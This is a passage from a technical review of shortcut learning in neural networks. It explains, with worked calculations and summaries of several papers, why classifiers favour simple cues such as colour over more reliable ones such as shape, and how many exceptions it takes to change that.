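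They also measured each cue's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to a network that follows that cue. Ordinary training on the figures nearly always produces a network that follows colour, so they first made networks that followed the other cues by training on all combinations of colour, shape, size and orientation, labelled by the chosen cue. They then shifted each network's weights by a random amount, retrained it on the original pictures, in which all the cues agree, and recorded how large the shift had to be for the network to stop following its cue.

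| Cue | Parameters in the smallest successful network | ResNet20's order of preference | Order by width of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Networks that followed colour still did so after large shifts, while those that followed shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the shift grew. Colour therefore comes first and orientation last on every measure, but the measures disagree on the order of size and shape, which is a considerable disagreement with only four cues. Shape has the wider basin even though it needs almost four times as many parameters as size and ResNet20 relies on it less. The measurements support the claim that colour wins because it is simple, but they can't reliably rank two cues that are closer in complexity.

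Scimeca and colleagues also examined the loss surface, which gives the training loss for every setting of the weights. The surface was wide and flat around networks that classified by colour, so small changes to the weights barely affected the loss. It was narrow and steep around networks that classified by orientation. They then found a curved path from a colour network to an orientation network along which the training loss stayed close to zero. Most networks on that path classified by colour, and only those near the orientation end classified by orientation.

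This is suggestive, but flatness may be weak evidence. In the faces data, the surface was steeper for gender than for age, although the networks preferred gender. Valle Pérez and colleagues also mention that rescaling a network's weights can turn a flat region into a sharp one. The path is also a single line through a space with thousands of dimensions, so its two parts may be a poor guide to the relative volumes of the regions around them.

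The parameter counts also have a weakness, because they partly measure how hard a cue is to learn, which is close to what they are supposed to explain. A small network may fail because no setting of its weights can express the cue, or because gradient descent didn't find a setting that does.

### Digits joined to photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with an example very similar to the black swan. A classifier that has to tell white swans from bears could use colour alone and misclassify only polar bears, or learn shape and be right almost always.

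One way to measure a cue's simplicity is to count the straight pieces its decision boundary needs, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler cue. Suppose a cue is a single number. If every swan scores above zero and every dog below, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands of scores (dog, swan, dog, swan, dog), the classifier needs four cuts, so the cue is more complex even though it predicts the label just as well.

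In artificial data with one single-cut cue and many banded cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the single-cut cue. Even with 249 banded cues, scrambling all of them left the networks' answers unchanged. Networks could still learn the banded cues, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the single-cut cue.

To test this with real pictures, Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from MNIST on top of photographs from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class had a zero above a car, and every picture in the other had a one above a truck. They trained four well-known convolutional networks on 50,000 of these stacked images. All four reached 100% accuracy and relied entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the test images, so that many zeros appeared above trucks, the networks' scores hardly changed.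 When they shuffled the digits instead, the scores were unrelated to the correct labels. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, labelled 95.4% of the photographs correctly when it trained on them alone.

The photographs are slightly less predictive than the digits (95.4% versus 100%), but this small difference hardly explains why the networks did not use the photographs at all.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that Shah and colleagues tested only the case where the digit always matched the label, and looked only at the networks' final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test using a ResNet-20, with other handwritten digits, clothing, or the cars and trucks below the digit. The lower picture always matched the label, while the upper digit matched it in 100%, 99% or 95% of the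 training pictures.

When the upper digit always matched, the network got 0% right on its worst combination of halves. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a simple decoder on the network's last convolutional layer, using pictures in which the two halves varied independently. The decoder could identify the lower picture with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing, even though the network hadn't used it in its answers. It was much less accurate for cars and trucks, the most complex of the three. But when 1% of the network's training pictures broke the match, the decoder identified the cars and trucks almost as accurately as a network trained on them alone.

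So the networks may hold much more information about the losing cue than their answers show, and a few conflict images in training make a large difference. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a network trained on digits and photographs classified only 51.92% of the photographs correctly when an average digit replaced the informative one. Ordinary retraining of the last layer raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding a loss term that pushes the last layer to preserve the information it receives raised accuracy by 7.21%. Some information about the photographs had therefore reached the last layer, but ordinary training had left it unused.

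Shah's result also depends on the training method. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds, restricting how the weights could change so that each round would learn different features from the earlier ones. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the photographs.

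These tests all use artificial pictures because features are easier to define in pictures assembled from parts, and researchers have no general and rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. In less artificial pictures the simpler cue often wins too, but not always. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* found that networks trained to recognise textures relied on a few broad, slowly varying patterns of light and dark, although fine detail predicted the label better. But *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes ResNets that were trained on images each containing a single object, and that ended up favouring shape even though they learned colour first.

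### Learning as compression

If a few exceptions can make a network learn the more complex cue, how many does it take? *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question by treating learning as a problem of sending a message.

Suppose two people have the same photographs, but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections for the photographs it gets wrong. A longer rule takes more bits to send but may need far fewer corrections. Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

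For *N* photographs, the expected length of the message is

*L* + *N* × *d*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *d* is the average number of bits per label. A label costs −log₂ *p* bits if the rule gives it probability *p*. A certain and correct prediction is free, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. This is the cross-entropy loss again, measured in bits.

The colour rule has a small *L*, and the shape rule a large one. If some of the training animals have the wrong colour for their label, however, the colour rule has the larger *d*. Its message starts out shorter but grows faster with each photograph. The two messages have the same length at the number of photographs *N*\* for which

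*L*(colour) + *N*\* × *d*(colour) = *L*(shape) + *N*\* × *d*(shape)

and rearranging gives

*N*\* = [*L*(shape) − *L*(colour)] / [*d*(colour) − *d*(shape)]

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to describe the shape rule, and the denominator is the number of extra bits needed per label under the colour rule. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and the colour rule needs 0.1 bit more per label, *N*\* is 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000. The shape rule then gives the shorter message only when there are more than 10,000 photographs.

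If a colour rule is wrong about 1.3% of the time and gives its predictions the right level of confidence, the labels take an average of 0.1 bit each to encode. The results below use the same calculation for other error rates, with a shape rule that never errs and still takes 1,000 extra bits.

| Share of photographs in which colour misleads | Extra bits per label under the colour rule | *N*\* | Misleading photographs among them |
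|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 2,100 | 210 |
| 1.3% | 0.100 | 10,000 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88,000 | 88 |
| 0% | 0 | none | none |

*N*\* rises steeply as exceptions become rarer, but the number of exceptions among the photographs changes much less. Under these assumptions, the result depends mostly on about a hundred black swans and white dogs, and very little on the thousands of ordinary photographs.

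In the original collection, colour always gives the right label, so the denominator is zero. Adding more white swans therefore never offsets the shape rule's extra bits, and its message stays longer than the colour rule's.

The compression account is closely related to the argument from abundance. Suppose random weights produce a rule with probability 2^(−*L*), and that rule assigns the training labels a joint probability of 2^(−*Nd*). The product of these probabilities is 2^(−(*L* + *Nd*)), so the rule with the shortest message is also the most probable one given the labels. If both rules fit perfectly, the odds in favour of colour remain 2^(*L*(shape) − *L*(colour)) to one, however many photographs there are.

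### When more data makes a network less reliable

More data doesn't always help, according to Marty and colleagues. Suppose that staff mislabelled 15% of the swan and dog photographs, and that tiny watermarks from different photo agencies help to predict these mistakes. The shape rule is then right for only 85% of the training labels, so encoding the labels with it takes 0.61 bits each. A rule that also uses the watermarks could need fewer bits per label, but its description would have to list every watermark. With enough photographs, the bits saved on the labels exceed those needed for the list, and the learner switches from the shape rule to one that will fail on photographs from a new agency.

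This gives two limits. Below *N*_min, a learner relies on the simple shortcut, here colour. Above *N*_max, it relies on the complex rule that exploits the watermarks. It relies on shape only between the two, so restricting the amount of data can keep it from learning the watermarks. This range may not exist, though. If the watermarks are few and easy to list, they may become worth learning before shape does.

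Marty and colleagues tested both limits on handwritten digits, each colored red or green. The task was to decide whether a digit was at least 5.

- *Lower limit.* The shape of the digit always gave the right label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had few training pictures and on shape when they had more.
- *Upper limit.* The researchers changed 15% of the labels, so that shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour alone was now useless, but each picture also had a strip of black and white pixels along one edge, drawn from 100 patterns, that showed how to interpret the colour. Someone who had learned the patterns could combine them with the colour to predict every label. The networks' reliance on shape peaked at a middling number of pictures and then fell as they learned the patterns.

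To predict where the switches would occur, the researchers needed *L* for each cue. They trained networks on increasing numbers of pictures in which only that cue predicted the label, and measured the loss on new pictures each time. They then added up how far the loss exceeded its final level as the number of examples grew. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

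Marty and colleagues compared the predicted switch with the observed one while varying how well the cues predicted the label and how many patterns there were, and found a correlation of 0.976. However, the real networks switched cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts a switch at a single point. The researchers suggest that near the switch a network may use a mixture of both cues, which their calculation leaves out because each of its candidate rules uses separate cues.

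That correlation is impressive, but it comes from fully connected networks with two hidden layers and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Estimating *L* means training a new network for every dataset size, and the researchers say that anything larger would have taken too much computation. The estimates also come from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict. The theory is therefore useful for predicting how a network behaves when cues compete from how it behaves on each cue separately, but it does not derive the preference for colour from the pictures alone.

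This account assumes that networks always learn the rule that gives the shortest message, as an ideal compressor would. But ordinary training minimises only the loss on the labels and has no explicit penalty for the length of the rule. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows why this might matter. They made the simple cue uninformative in 10% of the examples, so that encoding the labels with that cue alone would take an average of 0.1 bit per label, and kept the complex cues perfect. Their networks still relied only on the simple cue and got about 95% of the test examples right, although the same number of training examples was enough to learn the complex cues when the simple cue was absent.

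This doesn't refute the compression account, because a network may be able to learn a cue long before the cue saves more bits than it takes to describe. If a network has to guess for 10,000 examples before it learns a complex cue, *L* is about 10,000 bits, and saving 0.1 bit per label would justify the switch only after 100,000 examples. But the networks also got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, more than the simple cue allows, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. An ideal compressor would need extra bits for every exception it stored. When a network trained by gradient descent memorises an exception, it removes most of the loss that might otherwise have pushed it towards the complex cue.

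## What happens to the losing cue during training?

Training usually strengthens the losing cue too, but only until the classifier has fitted the training pictures using the winning cue. After that, little error remains to correct, and the losing cue almost stops getting stronger. A classifier with only two inputs shows this, and its training is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A classifier with two inputs

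Suppose the classifier receives two numbers for each picture, one for colour and one for shape. A white swan is (*a*, 1) and a black dog is (−*a*, −1), where *a* is the strength of the colour signal compared with the shape signal. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*(colour) × colour + *w*(shape) × shape

A positive score means "swan", a negative score means "dog", and both weights start at zero.

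At each step, gradient descent adds a small multiple of a swan's inputs to the weights and subtracts a small multiple of a dog's. Subtracting (−*a*, −1) is the same as adding (*a*, 1), so every training picture moves the weights in the same direction. After some training the weights are *ca* and *c*, where *c* is a positive number that keeps growing. A black swan has the inputs (−*a*, 1), so its score is

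*ca* × (−*a*) + *c* × 1 = *c*(1 − *a*²)

| Colour signal *a* | Score of a black swan | Label | Probability of "swan" for a black swan, once a white swan gets 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3*c* | dog | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.75*c* | swan | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | tie | 50% |

When *a* = 1, the small random starting weights determine the label. A black swan's score is the shape weight minus the colour weight, and every training step adds the same amount to both, so the score never changes. If the colour weight starts at 0.02 and the shape weight at 0.01, the score stays at −0.01 and the label is "dog". Another copy with different starting weights might label the image "swan". When *a* is well above or below 1, training soon outweighs the starting weights, and all copies produce the same label.

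Spreading a cue over more inputs has the same effect as raising its strength *a*. Suppose four pixels show the colour and one input shows the shape, each as +1 or −1. Training gives all five the same weight *c*, so a black swan scores −4*c* + *c* = −3*c*, the same as with *a* = 2. This fits Wolff and Wolff's finding that networks favour whichever feature covers more pixels.

### Gradient starvation

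Even when colour wins, this classifier still gives shape some weight. That weight grows along with the colour weight, and then the growth of both slows at the same time.

A picture's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. That probability depends on the picture's margin, which is its score if it shows a swan and the negative of that score if it shows a dog. At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the wrong label gets 50%. At a margin of 5, the wrong label gets 0.7%, so the picture's effect is about 75 times smaller. The effect shrinks for both cues' weights, even if colour supplied most of the margin.

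Suppose training in effect ends at a margin of 5. If the pictures had no colour, shape would have to supply all 5 points. With *a* = 1 it supplies 2.5, with *a* = 2 it supplies 1, and with *a* = 3 it supplies 0.5. The shape signal is the same in every case, but the classifier learns less from it as the colour signal gets stronger.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) made this idea precise by defining one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for an effect of frequency rather than strength. In that usage, features that appear in most pictures of a class slow the learning of features that appear in only some.

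Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and some examples contain both. The proof covers two labels, two weakly linked features and an extremely wide network, whose output changes almost linearly with its weights. Its "features" are mathematical directions defined by the network, and they may not match properties people have names for, such as colour.

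Their simplest demonstration doesn't depend on those assumptions. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane, where the two classes formed interlocking curves. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. They then moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the training points. They tried longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a different optimiser and a different architecture, but none of these restored the curved boundary.

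To counter starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's scores, a method they call spectral decoupling. The penalty prevents the network from reducing its loss indefinitely by becoming more confident about one cue, so some error remains from which it can learn other cues.

Spectral decoupling improved test accuracy on a task like that of Marty and colleagues, in which a network sorts red and green digits into low and high. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. Ordinary training got 23.7% of the test pictures right, and spectral decoupling got 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits got 73.0%.

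The network with the penalty had still learned colour. On images with the digits removed and only the colour left, it got only 9.4% correct, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions were much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when the digits were present.

This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used the test pictures to choose the size of the penalty, which was customary for this task but, as they say themselves, not valid in general. They had also given a quarter of the pictures the wrong label, so shape was right only 75% of the time in training. Colour was right more often, so the ordinary network was using the better cue for the data it had.

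Spectral decoupling would not change how the two-input classifier labels a black swan either. Its penalty on a picture's score also moves the weights along (*a*, 1), so it stops *c* from growing but leaves the ratio of the weights at *a* to 1. With *a* = 2, the classifier still labels a black swan as a dog, but with less confidence. The penalty can help only if the training set contains pictures in which the cues disagree.

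### How a perfectly reliable shape cue can lose

Even a single black swan in the training set would change the two-input classifier, because of where training leads. If some set of weights labels every training picture correctly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution. Up to a scale factor, this is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every picture a margin of at least 1.

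For white swans and black dogs with *a* = 2, the smallest weights are 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for shape, and the sum of their squares is 0.2. Using shape alone would take a weight of 1, which makes the sum five times as large. But if the collection also contains a black swan labelled "swan", any weight on colour lowers that picture's margin, and the smallest weights become 0 for colour and 1 for shape. Given enough training, the classifier would follow shape alone, however many white swans there were.

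Real networks don't behave like this, as Shah's experiment with 10% exceptions showed. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute the difference to noise. A photograph contains many accidental details besides colour and shape, and a network can use them to memorise the few pictures in which colour points to the wrong label. These pictures, in which the cues disagree, are called minority examples, and the rest are majority examples.

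A rough calculation shows why memorising can be easier than learning shape. Suppose there are ten minority examples, the colour signal is 10, the shape signal is 1, and each picture also has 1,000 random numbers with an average size of about 1.

- *Shape alone.* A weight of 1 gives every picture a margin of 1. The cost, measured by the sum of squares, is 1.
- *Colour plus memory.* A colour weight of 0.1 gives the majority examples a margin of 1 at a cost of only 0.01. It gives the minority examples a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 points. Adding 2/1,000 of a minority example's own random numbers to the weights (or subtracting them for a dog) raises its margin by about 2 and hardly affects other pictures, since their random numbers are unrelated. This costs 0.004 per picture, or 0.04 for all ten.

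The second solution has a penalty of about 0.05, a twentieth of the first solution's. It fits every training picture, but it will label a new black swan "dog" because it has memorised only the ones in the training set.

Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. In their setup, shape always gives the right label, and colour gives it with a fixed probability. Minority examples are those where colour points to the wrong label. If they make up less than a tenth of the training set, the noise has enough dimensions relative to the number of minority examples, and the colour signal is strong enough, then the max-margin solution depends more on colour than on shape and gets at most half of new minority examples right. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in these conditions, so it can't be used to calculate how many black swans would be enough.

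The theorem also applies to classifiers with fewer weights than training examples. This matters because researchers often attribute shortcuts to networks having more weights than they need.

In their main simulation, Puli and colleagues used a colour signal of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, 298 noise inputs and 1,000 training examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier labelled every training example correctly, and its loss was around a billionth. On new examples, it labelled about 90% of the majority correctly but only about 30% of the minority.

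They also criticise the two earlier explanations. Simplicity bias describes which cue a network learns first, but they argue that it doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the more predictive cue later. A key assumption of the starvation proof fails in their simulation, although spectral decoupling works there. But I would not treat starvation and margins as rival explanations, because in the two-input classifier both describe the same weights.

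As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. A classifier that relies on colour has larger margins for majority examples than for minority examples, while one that uses only shape can give all examples the same margin. They prove that in their linear setting, with more training examples than input dimensions, equal margins are possible only if the weights on colour and noise are zero.

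They tested four loss functions, including spectral decoupling, that fall as the margin grows to some threshold and then rise again. The simplest to describe treats a margin above the threshold as if it were the same distance below it, so with a threshold of 2, a margin of 3 counts as 1.

The tests used three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, it must tell whether a celebrity is blond, and few of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, it must tell whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain groups of people. The score is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. The researchers first chose the training settings using a validation set with shortcut labels, then repeated the tests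 without those labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss, shortcut labels | Four new losses, shortcut labels | Ordinary loss, no shortcut labels | Four new losses, no shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses did better than the ordinary loss in every test. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the first CelebA result for the ordinary loss has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

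The training settings also have a large effect on the results. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported a much larger gain on CelebA, from 40.35% to 83.24%, but they compared their method with a much weaker ordinary network. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could raise the ordinary network's result by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing very uneven.

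Suhail and Sethi saw the opposite effect: higher learning rates made networks depend more on a white patch. Their patch matched the label in every training picture, so there were no minority examples whose margins could lag behind. That may explain the difference, but neither experiment tests it.

Equal margins would not help with the original swan collection either, because the colour rule also gives equal margins when every swan is white and every dog is black.

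### A shortcut against a combination of inputs

The linear calculations treat shape as a single number that the classifier receives directly. A network has to compute shape from many inputs, which gives colour a further advantage. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse the simplest such case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each example in their model is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is "swan" if the first two numbers differ and "dog" if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, since half of the examples whose first number is +1, for instance, are swans. The third number is the shortcut. It agrees with the label in all examples except a fraction λ, called the minority. Each of the remaining *d* − 3 numbers is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability.

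The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Every training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so memorising them doesn't help.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. Here η is the learning rate, θ is the size of the starting weights, and the durations leave out constant factors.

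1. *Alignment*, for √(log *d* / *d*) / η steps. In each hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the output weight.
2. *Rapid growth*, for (log log *d*) / η steps. The two weights now reinforce each other, because a larger output weight speeds up the growth of the shortcut weight and vice versa. The shortcut weight grows exponentially. The XOR signal can grow at a similar rate, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, or 100 if there are 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase the network goes entirely by the shortcut on typical examples.
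3. *Suppression*, for (log *d* / log log *d* + log(1/θ)) / η steps, which is most of the training. The network is now right about the majority with a growing margin, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The growth of the XOR signal falls exponentially as the margin rises.

The third phase is gradient starvation in a network that has to learn a combination of inputs. By the theorem, accuracy at the end of this phase tends, with high probability, to 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as *d* grows. A similar network can learn XOR from about the same number of examples if there is no shortcut, so the failure isn't due to too little data.

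However, the theorem requires the share of minority examples, λ, to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. 1/log *d* falls slowly, from 0.22 for a hundred inputs to 0.07 for a million, but these values are not thresholds, because the theorem only concerns the limit as *d* goes to infinity. The theorem also describes the network after a certain number of training steps, and doesn't rule out that the network would learn XOR later.

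Only the third phase depends on this condition. The first two phases are the same when the share of minority examples is constant, so the network still starts out relying on the shortcut.

### How many black swans would change the outcome?

One recent condition might seem to answer this directly. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write β_s for the strength of the shortcut, β_c for the strength of the core feature, and α for the share of majority examples. A network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if

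β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority's share of the examples minus the minority's share. Each minority example cancels the effect of one majority example on the colour weight, while both kinds of example strengthen the shape weight.

For the two-input classifier, β_s is *a*² and β_c is 1. With *a* = 2, the condition becomes 4(2α − 1) > 1, so colour has the faster start only if α is above 62.5%. In a collection of 1,000 pictures, that means fewer than 375 black swans and white dogs in total. With *a* = 1.1, it means fewer than 87.

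But the condition covers only the start of training. Fazla and Hashemi prove that if it holds, then for some initial period the expected loss falls below its starting value of 0.69 for majority examples and rises above it for minority examples. They assume an extremely wide network with separate parts for the two cues. The theorem does not establish how long the period lasts or how the network will label a black swan afterwards. In the two-input classifier, a single black swan in the training data is eventually enough for the classifier to label black swans correctly, even though 375 would be needed to stop colour from dominating early in training.

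Fazla and Hashemi's simulation doesn't quite test the condition they prove. It uses a linear classifier like the one above, but it sets β to the size of each input, while the proof requires the square of that size. For a colour signal twice as strong as the shape signal, this moves the boundary from 62.5% to 75%. They report that the minority examples' behaviour changed where their formula predicted, but the derivation for a linear classifier supports using the square.

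The early lead is easy to observe in a real network. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and measured its scores for landbirds on land, using the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The background scores settled much sooner than the bird scores. An extension of their theory lets the strength of each cue vary from picture to picture, so the network's output for a black swan with an unusually clear outline could move towards "swan" from the first step while its output for others moves towards "dog".

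The rest of training depends on whether minority examples continue to produce errors. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied this for a constant share of minority examples, though they call their evidence preliminary. The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it matches its reliability, which means 90% confidence for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. At that point, the majority examples push the shortcut weight up exactly as hard as the minority examples push it down. But both groups still push the network towards the XOR rule, which is right for all of them.

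In simulations with a hundred inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank if the share of minority examples was large enough, and several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The hidden units had split into two groups, one for each cue, and the XOR group was larger when the minority share was larger. The network eventually labelled both majority and minority examples correctly, although it never entirely lost the shortcut.

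In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already found the same split in experiments, and that the network kept the shortcut after it had fully learned the core feature. They argue that this is why retraining only the last layer can work so well.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for how long a single idealised unit takes to switch. It starts at the point where the shortcut has stopped growing, and the XOR signal overtakes it after

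log(√γ / *s*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ)

units of time, where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), *s* is the size of the XOR signal at the start, and one unit of time is 1/η steps. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the average probability that the unit gives to the wrong label, which is the error that remains to drive learning. The table gives the results for a signal that starts at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05.

| Share of minority examples | Average probability of the wrong label | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
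|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 250 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,100 |
| 0% | 0% | never |

The unit takes longer to switch when exceptions are rarer. But with batches of a fixed size, the total number of minority examples it is trained on before the switch falls by only about two thirds from the first row to the third, while their share falls by 99%. The compression account leads to a similar conclusion through a different argument.

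This is encouraging for anyone who can collect some photographs of black swans, but the formula assumes fresh examples at every step. Engineers usually train on the same photographs many times, so a network can memorise the black swans by accidental details in the pictures. After that, training on those pictures no longer makes it rely more on shape.

Zhang and Liu (2026) offer some evidence in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* that irrelevant inputs interfere in this way. They trained small networks on a task where the label depended on a pair of hidden signs, much as in XOR. The relevant pair varied between examples, and the rarest pair determined the label in only 10% of them. The inputs also contained a misleading cue and a lot of random background.

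With ordinary training, accuracy on the rarest pair was between 55.6% and 67.6%, depending on the optimiser. Freezing the weights attached to the background at their random starting values raised accuracy to between 84.4% and 88.6%, although that pair was no more common than before. The network still received the background but could not adapt to it.

In another task, freezing such weights raised accuracy on the hardest examples from about 50% to about 70%. Hiding the irrelevant inputs after ordinary training did not help. Zhang and Liu don't establish what happens inside the networks. In a third task, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed near chance even when they removed all the irrelevant and misleading inputs. They also had to know in advance which inputs were irrelevant, and nobody knows this for the pixels of a photograph. But the results suggest that the same number of black swans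 will help a network more if it cannot easily memorise them.

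## Can an easily read cue beat a more reliable one?

An easily read cue can beat a more reliable one. When Hermann and Lampinen gave a network an easy cue that was right 80% of the time and a hard cue that was right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one.

To explain results like this, researchers distinguish a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. If one swan in twenty is black and one dog in twenty is white, colour has a predictivity of 95% and shape 100%, but colour may still be more available.

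### A 90% cue that lost to an 80% cue

Hermann and Lampinen's test used lists of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. The first 16 numbers carried the easy cue, which a single weighted sum can extract. The other 16 carried the hard cue, an exclusive-or of two of the numbers, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model.

The hard cue pointed to the correct label in 90% of the examples. The researchers varied how often the easy cue did so, from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each cue with new examples in which the other cue carried no information.

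When the easy cue was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy cue became more predictive, the network relied on it more, and switched to it while the hard cue was still more reliable.

Preferring the easy cue lowers accuracy. When the easy cue is right 80% of the time and the hard cue 90%, they disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the examples, and the hard cue is right in 69% of those. A network that always follows the easy cue gets 80% of new examples right, when it could get 90% by following the hard one.

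Hermann and Lampinen also tracked networks as they trained on data in which the easy cue was right only 65% of the time. Before training, a decoder could read the easy cue from the last hidden layer with about 75% accuracy, but it could not read the hard cue. The networks learned the easy cue first, then relied on it less as they learned the hard one. But the easy cue always kept some influence, and the networks' accuracy on the hard cue stayed below 80%.

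When the networks relied only on the easy cue, their last hidden layer retained little information about the hard cue. More powerful decoders, trained on 2,048 examples, recovered hardly any more of it. Retraining the last layer would therefore do little to help these networks use the hard cue.

The small training set may explain part of the preference. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, each label takes about 0.25 fewer bits to encode with a 90% cue than with an 80% cue, which adds up to 65 bits over 256 examples. If the hard rule takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, even an ideal compressor would use the easy one.

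### Changing availability without changing predictivity

Exclusive-or differs from a weighted sum in several ways, so this test can't show what makes a cue available. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues designed artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately.

Each example starts with two hidden numbers, called latent features. One is the core feature, and the other is a potential shortcut. In the swan problem, the shortcut could be how light the animal is, and the core feature how swan-like its outline is. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for swans and −μ for dogs. The sign of the number then predicts the label with predictivity ρ, where

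μ = √2 × erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, so one animal in ten falls on the wrong side of zero. A μ of 0.84 gives 80%.

The network receives 100 input numbers that mix the two features, and the researchers control the mixing in two ways:

- *Amplification.* They multiply a feature by a factor α and spread it over the 100 inputs in a random pattern of its own. A larger α makes the feature's trace in the input stronger but never changes its sign, so predictivity stays the same. This stands for both higher contrast and repetition over more pixels.
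- *Nesting.* They pass a feature through a random network of η layers before adding it to the input. The information survives, but a learner has to undo more layers to recover it.

Hermann and colleagues also describe availability as whatever makes a network use a feature more than we would expect from statistics alone. That description would make the claim that networks overuse available features true by definition. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set amplification and nesting before training, then check whether these change which features the network uses.

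### How much reliance is too much?

If a shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks, even the statistically optimal classifier uses it. Hermann and colleagues therefore define a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

They measure reliance by testing the classifier on a 30 by 30 grid of feature values, in which the two features agree as often as they disagree. Reliance is twice the difference between the share of answers that match the shortcut and the share that match the core feature, provided neither share is below half. The colour rule matches colour on every test item and shape on half of them, so its reliance on colour is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, while the shape rule's is −1.

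In most of the experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 90%, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, gives the optimal weights. Up to a common factor, they are

weight of shortcut = μ_s − 0.6 μ_c

weight of core = μ_c − 0.6 μ_s

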